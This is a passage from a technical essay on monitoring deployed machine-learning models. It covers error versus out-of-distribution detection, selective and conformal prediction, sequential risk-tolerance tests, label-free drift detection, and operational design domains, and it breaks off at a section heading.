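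The scores can still be useful, as the OpenOOD results showed, but an operator usually can't know in advance which OOD inputs the model will receive.

### From an unfamiliar input to a wrong answer

Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would miss errors on familiar inputs and reject correct predictions on unfamiliar ones. This is the main argument of *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, which introduced model scope, the set of inputs on which a model is correct. The ideal monitor accepts every input in this set and rejects all others. Guérin and colleagues call the task of approximating this monitor out-of-model-scope detection.

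One advantage of this definition is its clarity. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It isn't obvious at which step the images become OOD, but whether the classifier got a particular image right is a matter of fact, as long as the image still has a right answer.

Their main experiment paired three familiar datasets with nine OOD sets each: three with new classes, three with covariate shifts (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three with adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes meant to make a classifier fail. With two networks per dataset, this gave 54 scenarios. They first simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true OOD labels. Even with new classes, where every prediction on an OOD image is wrong by definition, the detector's median recall was below 93%,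 so it usually missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. It missed more under covariate shifts and attacks.

The result for new classes depends heavily on how common they are. Suppose a classifier with 93% accuracy is given 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 images of new classes. It makes 700 errors on the familiar images and 10,000 on the new ones, so a perfect OOD detector catches 93% of the errors. If instead only 1,000 images in a million come from new classes, the classifier makes 69,930 errors on familiar images, and the same detector catches 1.4% of the errors. When OOD inputs are rare in deployment, most errors will probably be on familiar inputs.

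Under covariate shift, a perfect OOD detector also rejects many correct predictions. At the brightness level with 55.2% accuracy, it would reject all 10,000 brightened test images, including the 5,520 that the classifier got right.

The monitor that best detects OOD inputs may therefore not be the best at detecting the model's errors. Suppose a model makes 40 errors on 800 familiar inputs and 80 errors on 200 OOD inputs.

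| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs rejected | 180 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Familiar inputs rejected | 20 of 800 | 60 of 800 |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 73 of 120 | 105 of 120 |
| Correct predictions rejected | 127 of 880 | 55 of 880 |

Monitor A is much better at finding OOD inputs, but monitor B catches more errors and interrupts less. B can do this because it rejects mainly the OOD inputs that the model gets wrong.

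Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and found that they ranked differently on detecting model errors than on detecting out-of-distribution inputs. One of them, Outside-the-Box, rejects inputs whose features fall outside boxes drawn around the training features. It clearly had the highest recall for errors, but the out-of-distribution results didn't show this.

They also found an easy way to improve the monitor. Their CIFAR-10 network misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images, and engineers usually include such images in the data that define normal behavior. Leaving misclassified training images out raised the average recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. Quality engineers do much the same when they remove faulty stretches of data before setting control limits.

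*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) finds that four separate research fields study failure detection, each with its own metrics and baselines, and that most work ignores failures caused by input shifts that leave the right answer unchanged. *TrustLoRA* (2025) points out that OOD detection, as usually formulated, accepts misclassified images as long as they belong to known classes.

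Dario and colleagues use the looser definition of scope, which requires only acceptable accuracy. It therefore also suits models that output a quantity, such as a distance, and are almost never exactly right. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* instead counts an input as in scope if the model's internal representation contains the features its predictions have been shown to depend on. A monitor can check this without knowing the right answer, but a model can represent all the relevant features and still combine them wrongly.

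### Choosing a threshold without knowing the threat

To compare their monitors, Guérin and colleagues set most thresholds at the value that worked best on labelled test data. An operator can't do this for a threat that hasn't appeared yet. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang and colleagues measured how much this matters. They built 24 monitors, tested each against nine threats, and tuned the thresholds on four kinds of data:

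- familiar data only
- familiar data and the threat in the test
- familiar data and the eight other threats
- familiar data and all nine threats

Detectors performed best when tuned for the threat they would be tested on. Tuning on all nine threats was no better than tuning on the eight that excluded the test threat, apparently because examples of the test threat made up too small a part of the data. When the test threat was unknown, tuning on familiar data alone worked better than adding a general collection of threats. Published results for detectors tuned on the test threat are therefore likely to be too optimistic about unforeseen threats.

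The choice of what to optimise also mattered. Dang and colleagues began with F1, which combines recall (the share of wrong predictions that the monitor rejects) with precision (the share of rejected predictions that are wrong). In 116 of 864 experiments, this led to a threshold that rejected everything. If three quarters of the predictions in the tuning data are wrong, rejecting them all gives a recall of 100%, a precision of 75% and an F1 of 86%. They had more success with the g-mean:

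g-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Specificity is the share of correct predictions that the monitor accepts. A monitor that rejects everything has a specificity of 0, so its g-mean is 0 too. Thresholds tuned this way score higher on both F1 and g-mean than the conventional threshold, which accepts 95% of correct predictions. But an operator who needs to keep interruptions rare might still prefer the conventional threshold.

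### Why an operator might still reject unfamiliar inputs

Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by whether they catch errors. That is sensible for comparing monitors on labelled data, but operators also have good reason to reject unfamiliar inputs because nobody has tested the model on them. Suppose a model has been right on all 20 night-time photographs it was tested on. Its error rate at night could still be as high as 14%, using a 95% confidence bound. Without any night-time tests, there is no useful bound, so an operator can reasonably reject a night-time photograph even if the model would have got it right.

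The model's own confidence can't fully replace this check. Valentin (2022) points out in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* that an uncertainty estimate is also an output of the model, so, like the prediction, it may be wrong on new kinds of input. The threshold experiments suggest that a monitor tuned to catch known errors has a similar weakness.

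However, a definition of "unfamiliar" has to allow for harmless differences from the training data. Valentin gives the example of a runway photograph with an eagle in one corner. Even if the training data contained no eagles, a good landing system should ignore the bird. He proposes counting an input as in-distribution if a right answer exists, the uncertainty estimate is reliable, and models trained in somewhat different ways give similar predictions. Agreement is the easiest of these to check, but it doesn't prove that an input is in-distribution. He notes that linear models trained on the same data tend to agree even about inputs far outside it, where they may all be wrong.

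The case for OOD detection in principle is therefore stronger than the case for the detectors now available. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested a system with two thresholds, which accepts a prediction only if the input looks familiar enough and the model is confident enough. On OpenOOD, adding an OOD score to MSP helped noticeably with far-OOD data but very little with near-OOD data. The paper reports the best result over all pairs of thresholds, so adding a second score can never make the result worse, and only the size of the gain is informative. The results support keeping a separate check for obviously foreign inputs, but not relying on it to catch subtle ones.

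### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, the model answers only when a score passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The operator chooses an acceptable selective risk and then tries to maximize coverage.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) gives a small example with a CIFAR-10 classifier that is 92.92% accurate. MSP separated the classifier's errors from its correct predictions with an AUROC of 92.3%, compared with 82.2% for distance in feature space. In this example, low confidence in the label was a good sign that the classifier would get a familiar input wrong, even though it is a poor sign that an input is OOD.

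To choose a threshold, Gogulapati set aside labelled images that had played no part in training the classifier. If a threshold accepts m of these images and k of the answers are wrong, a standard formula gives an upper bound on the true error rate. When k is 0, the bound is

U = 1 − δ^(1/m)

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With δ = 0.05, certifying an error rate of at most 5% takes 59 accepted images without a single error. But someone who tries many thresholds is likely to find one that looks good by luck. Gogulapati allowed for 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size by dividing δ by 315, which raises the requirement to 171 images without an error.

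With 1,000 labelled images, the best score for deciding which images the system should answer was entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. The system answered 84.82% of test images, and 2.05% of those answers were wrong, below the 5% target. With 250 images, no threshold based on distance could meet the target. These numbers come from one training run on one dataset, but it is generally harder to find a threshold that meets an error target with few labelled examples.

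The guarantee holds only if the labelled images and the future inputs are independent draws from the same population, and it covers the average error rate, not any particular image. In the earlier hospital example, suppose the model answers 90% of common cases and 50% of rare cases, with error rates of 1% and 12% on the cases it answers. The selective risk is then 1.3% at the first hospital if 5% of its patients are rare cases, and 4.0% at the second if 40% are. A guarantee from the first hospital that the selective risk is at most 2% would be false at the second, even with the same model and threshold.

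*Know When to Abstain* (2025) calls covariate shift a critical but underexplored problem for selective prediction. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) derives a guarantee for this case from labelled data from the old setting and unlabelled inputs from the new one. The guarantee assumes that the relation between inputs and errors stays the same, and that no kind of input is more than B times as common in the new setting as in the old. In the hospital example, rare cases become eight times as common, so B must be at least 8. No value of B is large enough for a kind of input that never occurred in the old setting, such as images from a new type of scanner.

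### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of refusing to answer. The operator chooses how often the set should contain the right answer, say 90% of the time. A simple version works as follows:

1. Take 99 labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. For each case, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
3. Sort these numbers and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
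4. For a new input, include every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

If the model gives a new photograph 50% for cat, 35% for dog and 15% for fox, the set is cat and dog. A larger set indicates to the operator that the prediction is less certain. The 90% guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate, because poor probabilities just lead to larger sets.

Conformal prediction requires the labelled cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) explains that acting on only some of the cases can break this condition. Suppose a system acts only when its prediction set contains a single label. Out of 1,000 sets, 600 might have one label, which is right in 510 cases, and the other 400 might have several labels, which include the right one in 390 cases. The sets contain the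 right answer in 900 cases, which meets a 90% guarantee, but the system is wrong in 15% of the cases on which it acts. The paper's method restores the condition for selection rules that don't depend on the order of the cases.

The error rate among accepted answers is also hard to control because a stricter threshold can raise it. If 5 of 100 accepted answers are wrong and a stricter threshold removes 20 correct ones, the error rate rises from 5% to 6.25%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) proves a bound for such cases that depends on the stability of the method used to choose the threshold.

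A change in the population is a more serious problem. Valentin notes that the proof of coverage doesn't hold for samples from another distribution, so a 90% guarantee obtained from daytime photographs doesn't apply to photographs taken at night. When an input belongs to a class absent from training, no set of the model's labels can contain the right answer.

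## How is a tolerance for worse performance defined and tested?

To apply the tolerance-based rule, R̄ₜ ≤ R₀ + ε, an operator has to estimate the risks R̄ₜ and R₀ from a limited number of labelled cases. The operator therefore needs a statistical test that can distinguish a real rise in the error rate from random variation, and that stays reliable for as long as the model is in use.

### Harmful and benign shifts

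Podkopaev and Ramdas, in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call a shift harmful if it raises the risk by more than the tolerance, and benign otherwise. In one of their simulations, two classes overlap, and the classifier is the best possible for data in which class 1 makes up 25% of cases. Its error rate on such data is about 13%. The error rate doubles to about 26% if class 1 grows to 75% of cases, but falls to about 9% if class 1 shrinks to 10%. An alarm about the shift to 10% would lead someone to investigate, and perhaps retrain, a model that has become more accurate.

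Tests for any change in the data can't distinguish harmful changes from benign ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas ran one on the same problem while class 1 grew slowly from 10% to 45% of cases, which is benign, and again while it grew from 50% to 85%, which is harmful. The test behaved similarly both times. Its evidence of a change can also fade as the new data become the norm.

How bad a change looks to a person is also a poor guide to how much it harms a model. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean handwritten digits, then gave it digits that had motion blur, had a zigzag line across them, or were moved in a random direction. With a tolerance of 10%, only moving the digits was consistently harmful, although it would arguably bother a person least.

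An operator may still want to record benign shifts, for the same reason the engineer with the fine lathe wanted to know why the average diameter had moved. But logging a shift is much less disruptive than raising an alarm that takes the model out of service.

The tolerance can be a fixed number of percentage points, or it can be relative to the original risk R₀, so that the limit is (1 + ε)R₀. The operator can also ignore the original risk and set a performance floor, such as 80% accuracy.

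### The test step by step

The test compares a pessimistic estimate of the original risk with an optimistic estimate of the current one:

1. Before deployment, measure the model's average loss on labelled cases that played no part in training. Add a margin for chance to get U₀, an upper limit on the original risk.
2. In use, average the loss over all the cases labelled so far. Subtract a margin to get Lₜ, a lower limit on the risk since deployment.
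3. Raise an alarm if Lₜ > U₀ + ε.

Both margins make an alarm less likely, so an alarm means that the risk has probably exceeded the tolerated level. The probability of a false alarm is at most the sum of the probabilities that each limit is wrong. To keep it at or below 5%, the operator can allow a 2.5% chance of error in each limit.

The test works for any kind of shift, including one that keeps changing, but it requires independent cases and a loss with a known maximum. Without that maximum, a few enormous losses that haven't happened yet could account for most of the risk.

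The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that a model is within tolerance, because a model with very few labelled cases will almost never set off the alarm, however badly it performs.

### A worked example

Suppose an operator knows that a model's original error rate was 10% and sets a tolerance of 5 percentage points, so the line is at 15%. In use, the model gets 18% of the labelled cases wrong. If the operator looks at the data only once, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for averages of numbers between 0 and 1, gives the lower limit

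L = observed error rate − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of labelled cases and δ is the accepted probability that the limit is wrong. With δ = 0.05, the results are:

| Labelled cases | Margin | Lower limit | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 14.1% | No |
| 2,000 | 2.7 points | 15.3% | Yes |

At an observed error rate of 18%, three percentage points above the 15% limit, the alarm requires at least 1,665 labeled cases. If the observed rate were 16%, only one point above the limit, it would require about 15,000, nine times as many.

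The example understates the number of cases needed because it assumes that the operator knows the original error rate. In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas had 1,000 labelled cases from the original setting, and the upper limit on the error rate was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured rate. Adding 2.5 points here would raise the threshold to 17.5%, and it would then take about 60,000 cases for an observed rate of 18% to trigger the alarm. Collecting more labels before deployment can therefore greatly reduce the total number needed.

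### Looking more than once

The limits in the table hold when the operator fixes the sample size in advance and tests once. Someone who tests a separate batch every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Repeated tests on a growing sample aren't independent, so the chance rises more slowly, but it keeps rising. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, a standard limit was wrong about 10% of the time, as intended, when they tested once. When they kept testing as the sample grew to 1,000, the share of runs with at least one mistake soon rose well above 10%.

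One remedy is to divide the 10% among the looks, for example 5% for the first, 2.5% for the second, and so on. The tenth look gets only about 0.01%. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that with this division the limits don't get tighter as data accumulate, because each look has to meet a much stricter standard than the last. Reducing the portions more slowly works better but still wastes data, because it doesn't account for the overlap between successive looks, which share most of their cases.

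A confidence sequence solves the problem more efficiently. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, define it as a series of ranges C₁, C₂, … for an unknown quantity θ such that

P(θ is in Cₜ for every t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − α

A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after every case, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value. The operator can therefore check after every case and stop whenever the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary 95% confidence interval gives this guarantee only for a single check at a time chosen in advance.

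Some of these methods, including the one in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025), work like a gambler repeatedly betting that the model's risk exceeds the tolerance. The gambler starts with $1 and can't go into debt. If the risk is within tolerance and the odds are fair, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting goes on. A method that raises an alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

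The price of continuous monitoring is a wider margin. Shekhar and Ramdas give a formula for measurements with a standard deviation of 1, and halving it makes it suitable for errors scored as 0 or 1:

margin = 0.85 √((ln ln 2t + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)) / t)

After 2,000 cases, with α = 0.05, the margin is about 4.6 points. The lower limit in the example is then 13.4%, so there is no alarm. If the observed error rate stays at 18%, the alarm comes after roughly 4,900 cases instead of 1,665. This overstates the delay a little, because the formula also gives an upper limit, which the operator doesn't need. Formulas that account for how much the losses actually vary can also give tighter limits, and Podkopaev and Ramdas found that they raised alarms earlier.

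A test that treats cases as independent will give overconfident results if they depend on each other. For example, 2,000 frames from a car's camera on one foggy drive contain far less information than 2,000 frames from separate drives. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) describes a related failure in models that keep adapting during use. Dependence among the model's forecast errors can carry over to the monitor's scores, and the adaptation can make that dependence worse.

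### When the right answers arrive late

The test can use labels that arrive late or in batches, but it can't raise an alarm before they arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes how a bank may learn that a card payment was fraudulent only days or weeks later, when the customer complains. A hospital may wait months or years to learn whether a prediction was right. If a bank scores 10,000 payments a day and the labels take 30 days, it makes 300,000 decisions before it can check those from the first day.

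A common shortcut is to estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. If the confidence matches how often the model is right, so that it is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident, its average confidence is a good estimate of its accuracy. Solozobov points out that this estimate becomes unreliable when the relation between inputs and right answers changes, because the confidence is then wrong too. The estimate is usually too high in that case, so it falsely reassures the operator.

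### Combining true and model-made labels

Even when people could label cases promptly, labelling all of them may cost too much. Prediction-powered risk monitoring, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in February 2026, combines a few true labels with many labels made by another model. At each step, the estimate of the risk is

R̂ = ηA + (B − ηC)

- A is the average loss on the unlabelled inputs, according to the model-made labels.
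- B is the average loss on the labelled inputs, according to the true labels.
- C is the average loss on the same labelled inputs, according to the model-made labels.
- η is a weight that determines how much the estimate relies on the model-made labels.

Suppose η = 1 and the model-made labels give an error rate of 15% on 1,500 unlabelled inputs. On 100 other inputs, the error rate is 18% with the true labels and 14% with the model-made labels. The model-made labels seem to underestimate the error rate by 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 15% + 4% = 19%.

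Poor model-made labels don't bias this estimate, because the correction cancels their errors on average. The limit on false alarms therefore holds however bad the labelling model is. But poor labels can make the estimate noisier. Suppose each step has one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs, and true and model-made labels give the same overall error rate. With η = 1, the variance falls by about half if the losses computed from the two kinds of label have a correlation of 0.8, but rises by about a quarter if the correlation is 0.4. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust η using the previous 60 steps, so that the estimate relies less on model-made labels when they have been uninformative.

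The method was tested on two main tasks, with one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs per step. In the first, an image classifier received increasingly noisy photographs. In the second, a small language model answered questions, which from step 200 onwards included hard ones that a larger model had answered incorrectly.

| | Images | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk crosses the line | step 600 | step 280 |
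| Alarm with both kinds of label | about step 760 | about step 500 |
| Alarm with true labels only | about step 800 | about step 530 |

The model-made labels reduced the delay from 200 steps to 160 on the images and from 250 to 220 on the questions. This reduction is useful but modest, given that the monitor used 15 extra inputs at every step. A monitor with no true labels raised no alarm on the images during the experiment.

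The alarm comes sooner with a better labelling model. On the questions, it came at about step 509 on average when a language model with 3 billion parameters made the labels, and at about step 450 when GPT-4.1 did. The classifier or language model under test can also label its own inputs. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on the images, with a loss based on the model's confidence, the alarm came at step 760 instead of 790.

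By default, these experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, much more than the 5% in the example above. A stricter limit would delay all the alarms.

### Monitoring with no labels

Without true labels, a monitor has to assume something about how errors relate to inputs. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict how large the first model's error will be on each input. Predicting the error can be easier than the original task, because the second model only has to recognise the kinds of input on which the first does badly.

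The second model flags an input when its predicted error is above a threshold. Amoukou and colleagues use labelled data from the original setting to choose the threshold, so that the flags catch as many large errors as possible while at most 20% of flags are false. Suppose the model originally flags 10% of inputs, with 8% having large errors and 2% being false flags. If it flags 20% of inputs in use, and false flags are still at most 2% of inputs, then at least 18% of inputs have large errors. The monitor raises an alarm if this minimum, after allowing for chance, is too far above the original rate of large errors.

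The limit on false alarms depends on false flags not becoming more common in use. A new camera could break this condition by making harmless images look difficult to the second model. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that the condition always holds exactly. In one set of experiments, the share of flags that were false after a shift was almost always below 25%, but it sometimes reached 40%. An operator without labels can't tell which case applies.

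They tested the method on more than 7,000 artificial shifts in four datasets. It detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. They also trained models to predict income from US census data for one state in 2014 and applied each model to other states and years. In this test, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts, but 1.9% of its alarms were false. They counted any rise in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been too small to matter.

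Other signals, such as disagreement between models, can replace the error predictor. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) use disagreement in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, and report few false alarms when the data shifts but the model doesn't get worse.

However, no method can detect a change without labels if the change does not affect the inputs. Fraudsters, for example, can change their methods while keeping their payments similar to ordinary ones. Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions by adding artificial changes and hiding the labels for 30 to 180 days. A combination of label-free signals detected every change that affected the inputs, but none that affected only the relation between the inputs and fraud. Even a small random sample of true labels would contain some evidence of such a change, which is a strong reason to keep collecting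 one.

### Errors that an average hides

A model can stay within tolerance on average while becoming useless for a small group. If a group makes up 2% of cases and its error rate rises from 10% to 60%, the overall error rate rises by only one point. Such weaknesses are fairly common in practice. For example, Amoukou and colleagues used a network that does badly on blond men in a collection of celebrity portraits, who are usually too few to affect the average much.

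An operator can monitor each group separately, but this takes many more labels. The alarm in the worked example required 1,665 labelled cases. An operator who labels at random would need to label about 83,000 cases to get that many from a group that makes up 2% of cases. Deliberately labelling more cases from the group avoids most of this extra labelling. An operator who monitors ten groups and wants to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% must also limit the chance for each group to 0.5%, which raises the requirement to about 2,950 cases per group.

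The operator also has to know which groups to monitor. Ackerman, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning Model Drift Detection Via Weak Data Slices*, use rules about the inputs to define regions of the data called slices. After deployment, their method checks for changes in these slices that suggest the model's performance will change, without needing new labels. This can reveal groups that nobody thought to list, but only if such rules can describe them.

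An average of errors also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose a model reads 10,000 scans, misses 20 tumours and raises 980 false alarms. Later, on another 10,000 scans, it misses 100 tumours and raises 900 false alarms. Its error rate is 10% both times. Podkopaev and Ramdas fix this by allowing a different weight for each class. If a missed tumour has a weight of 1 and a false alarm has a weight of 0.01, the risk rises from about 0.003 to 0.011.

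But these differences are small on a scale that goes up to 1, so a single test using Hoeffding's inequality would need about 24,000 labelled scans to detect the rise, even with no tolerance. Formulas that adapt to the variance need fewer, because most scans have a loss of 0. Even so, a serious error that happens once in 100,000 cases is too rare for this kind of test to be much use, and the operator would do better to investigate each such error.

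### How quickly a running average reacts

The basic test averages the risk over the whole time since deployment, so a long good record can hide a recent failure. Suppose the limit is an error rate of 15%, and a model handles 10,000 cases at 10% before its rate jumps to 18%. Even if the operator sees every error, the average doesn't reach the limit for another 16,667 cases. If the jump came after 100,000 cases, it would take another 166,667. The delays reported by Zhang and colleagues exclude this period because they are counted from when the average crosses the limit. In their language-model test, the hard questions began 80 steps before the crossing.

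Shekhar and Ramdas deal with this by computing a second confidence sequence that starts from the latest case and works backwards. If the model has recently got worse, the backward limits settle near the new error rate while the forward limits are still near the old one. The monitor raises an alarm when the backward sequence's lower limit is above the forward sequence's upper limit. This detects any rise in risk, but an operator could add a tolerance by requiring a gap of ε between the two limits.

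In this method, a longer record of good performance doesn't increase the expected delay in detecting a change, provided the record was long enough to establish the original risk. The delay depends mostly on the size of the change, and halving the change makes the delay about four times as long. In one simulated run, the average of the measurements rose by 0.4 standard deviations after 800 cases, and the method detected the change after 1,264.

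The method will eventually raise false alarms. It guarantees only that the average number of cases before a false alarm is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2. With α = 0.001, this is about 500, so a model that handles 10,000 cases a day could have 20 false alarms a day. To guarantee an average of 100 days between them, the operator needs α = 0.0000005. But the bound on the delay grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so this change roughly doubles it at most.

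*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* presents one of several methods that test the risk at each moment instead of its average. These methods suit an operator who can't accept even a brief failure. Zhang and colleagues use the running average because they want to detect lasting deterioration, and retraining a model after every brief drop in performance would be expensive.

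### When people act on the predictions

All these tests rely on labels that show whether the model was right. But people often use a prediction to prevent the outcome it predicts. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians who trust the model give high-risk patients a follow-up appointment after five days. Suppose the model correctly predicts that 40 out of 100 such patients would return without follow-up, and the appointments reduce the number to 20. The effective follow-up makes the model appear to overestimate the risk by a factor of two, which may trigger an alarm.

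*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes the same problem in a sepsis warning system that estimates a patient's chance of septic shock under standard care alone. Once doctors respond to a warning with extra treatment, nobody can observe what would have happened under standard care.

Retraining on such data can do harm. The new model would give patients of this kind a low risk, because the data show them rarely returning to hospital. If clinicians then stopped offering follow-up, the patients would start returning again.

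One approach is to measure the model's accuracy only on patients who received standard care. This works if the medical record contains everything that influenced both the clinicians' choices and the outcome, so that an analyst can adjust for it. If clinicians gave extra care to patients who looked frail, and the record doesn't mention frailty, the remaining patients will be healthier than their records suggest.

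A random sample avoids that assumption. A bank that blocks every suspicious payment never learns which ones were genuine, but it can let a small random share through to find out, although this allows some extra fraud. A hospital can't withhold treatment from patients with suspected sepsis in the same way, so the operators of some of the most important models have to rely on statistical adjustment and accept that the measured risk is less certain than calculated.

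## Who states the conditions a model is meant for, and in what form?

Under the normative definition, someone decides which jobs a model should be used for, a question that a measured error rate doesn't settle. They write the decision down, usually before the model goes into use. For a self-driving car, the document is an operational design domain (ODD). For a medical model, it may be the instructions that come with the product, and for a model anyone can download, it is often a page called a model card.

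### The operational design domain of a car

Much of the vocabulary of automated driving comes from SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts systems into levels. A Level 3 system does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person has to take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system also works only under certain conditions but doesn't rely on a person to take over. A Level 5 system isn't limited to certain conditions.

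Ryan and McDermid's *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* quotes J3016's definition of the operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions in which a system or one of its features "is specifically designed to function". These include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and any road or traffic features that must be present or absent. California and the EU use similar definitions in their rules. A condition belongs to the ODD because engineers designed the system to work in it, regardless of how well it works there.

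ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), numbered 34503, provides a common format for an ODD that both people and software can read. It sorts the conditions under three headings:

- Scenery covers the fixed surroundings, such as zones, junctions, lanes, signs and the road surface.
- Environmental conditions include weather, light and connectivity.
- Dynamic elements include other traffic and the vehicle's own speed.

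The standard also separates the ODD from the target operational domain, the set of conditions in the place where the vehicle will drive. If a city has trams and the ODD excludes them, an engineer can spot the mismatch before the first trip.

Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes where and when they may carry passengers in California. Arranged under ISO's headings, it comes to this:

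| Heading | Waymo's ODD in California |
|---|---|
| Scenery | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, inside a mapped area |
| Environmental conditions | All times of day and night, all rain and fog, but no driverless operation with widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Dynamic elements | All speed limits, with no stated restriction on traffic |

This ODD is very broad. Software could not enforce its one weather exclusion until someone decided how much snow counts as "widespread".

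California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which Waymo's cars may drive themselves. Within the ODD, Waymo reserves the right to restrict its cars further at certain times of day, around certain road features or in certain weather, and it can change these extra limits on its own. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approves the plan for keeping passengers safe, and in August 2026 it did so for an expanded service area and a new type of vehicle.

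Regulators can also limit which operating conditions a manufacturer may choose. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without help from the driver, the manufacturer defines these conditions within limits the regulation sets.

### What happens when a car leaves its domain

A car can leave its ODD during a trip, for example when snow begins to settle. The usual response is to reach a minimal risk condition. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when the trip can't continue. The possible reasons it lists include leaving the ODD, mechanical breakdown and a driver's failure to respond to a request to take over.

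At Level 4 the system must bring the car to a stop itself, but at Level 3 a person may have to take over and either drive on or stop safely. FAME's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024), an entry in a European glossary of automated mobility, points out that driving and coping with an exit from the ODD are separate functions, so a system that can do one may be unable to do the other.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the UN's requirements for automated driving set out when a car must reach a minimal risk condition but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Under the proposed guidance, the car should be fully stopped with the parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights flashing. The two simplest manoeuvres in ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) are a straight stop and a stop within the lane. A commentary from the Stanford Center for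 Internet and Society (2022) finds the term "minimal risk condition" ambiguous in J3016 too, where it applies when a trip "cannot or should not be continued".

Stopping can also cause problems. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they handled more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation before proceeding, and so many did so at once that a backlog formed and some cars held up traffic. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. An ODD that lists conditions for a single car can easily miss a problem that arises only when the whole fleet meets the same condition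 at once.

### A flooded road in Texas

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. The car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Waymo reported this in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) places the event in San Antonio, Texas, during severe weather.

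A better out-of-distribution detector probably wouldn't have helped, because the car had already detected the hazard but responded to it wrongly. Waymo said the defect could make a car on a faster road slow down but not stop for a lane that might be impassable.

That same day, Waymo changed what it calls the "approved scope of operation" of 3,791 cars. It used weather-related controls and new maps to keep them away from faster roads at the times and places where flooding was most likely. Four days later, its safety board decided on a recall. The permanent remedy was still under development when the regulator, NHTSA, acknowledged the recall on 11 May in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

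New maps and weather controls don't make a car better at handling water. Waymo could move a road from inside the operating envelope to outside it between morning and evening, even if the rain and the car's driving ability stayed the same. The first restrictions seem to have been too narrow. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

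Waymo's California operational design domain (ODD) doesn't apply in Texas, but it shows how a condition like this can be left out. It covers "all rain" but doesn't mention standing water. Standing water is a condition of the road surface, which ISO's standard lists separately from weather, so a description of the weather alone will omit it.

### Permission and ability

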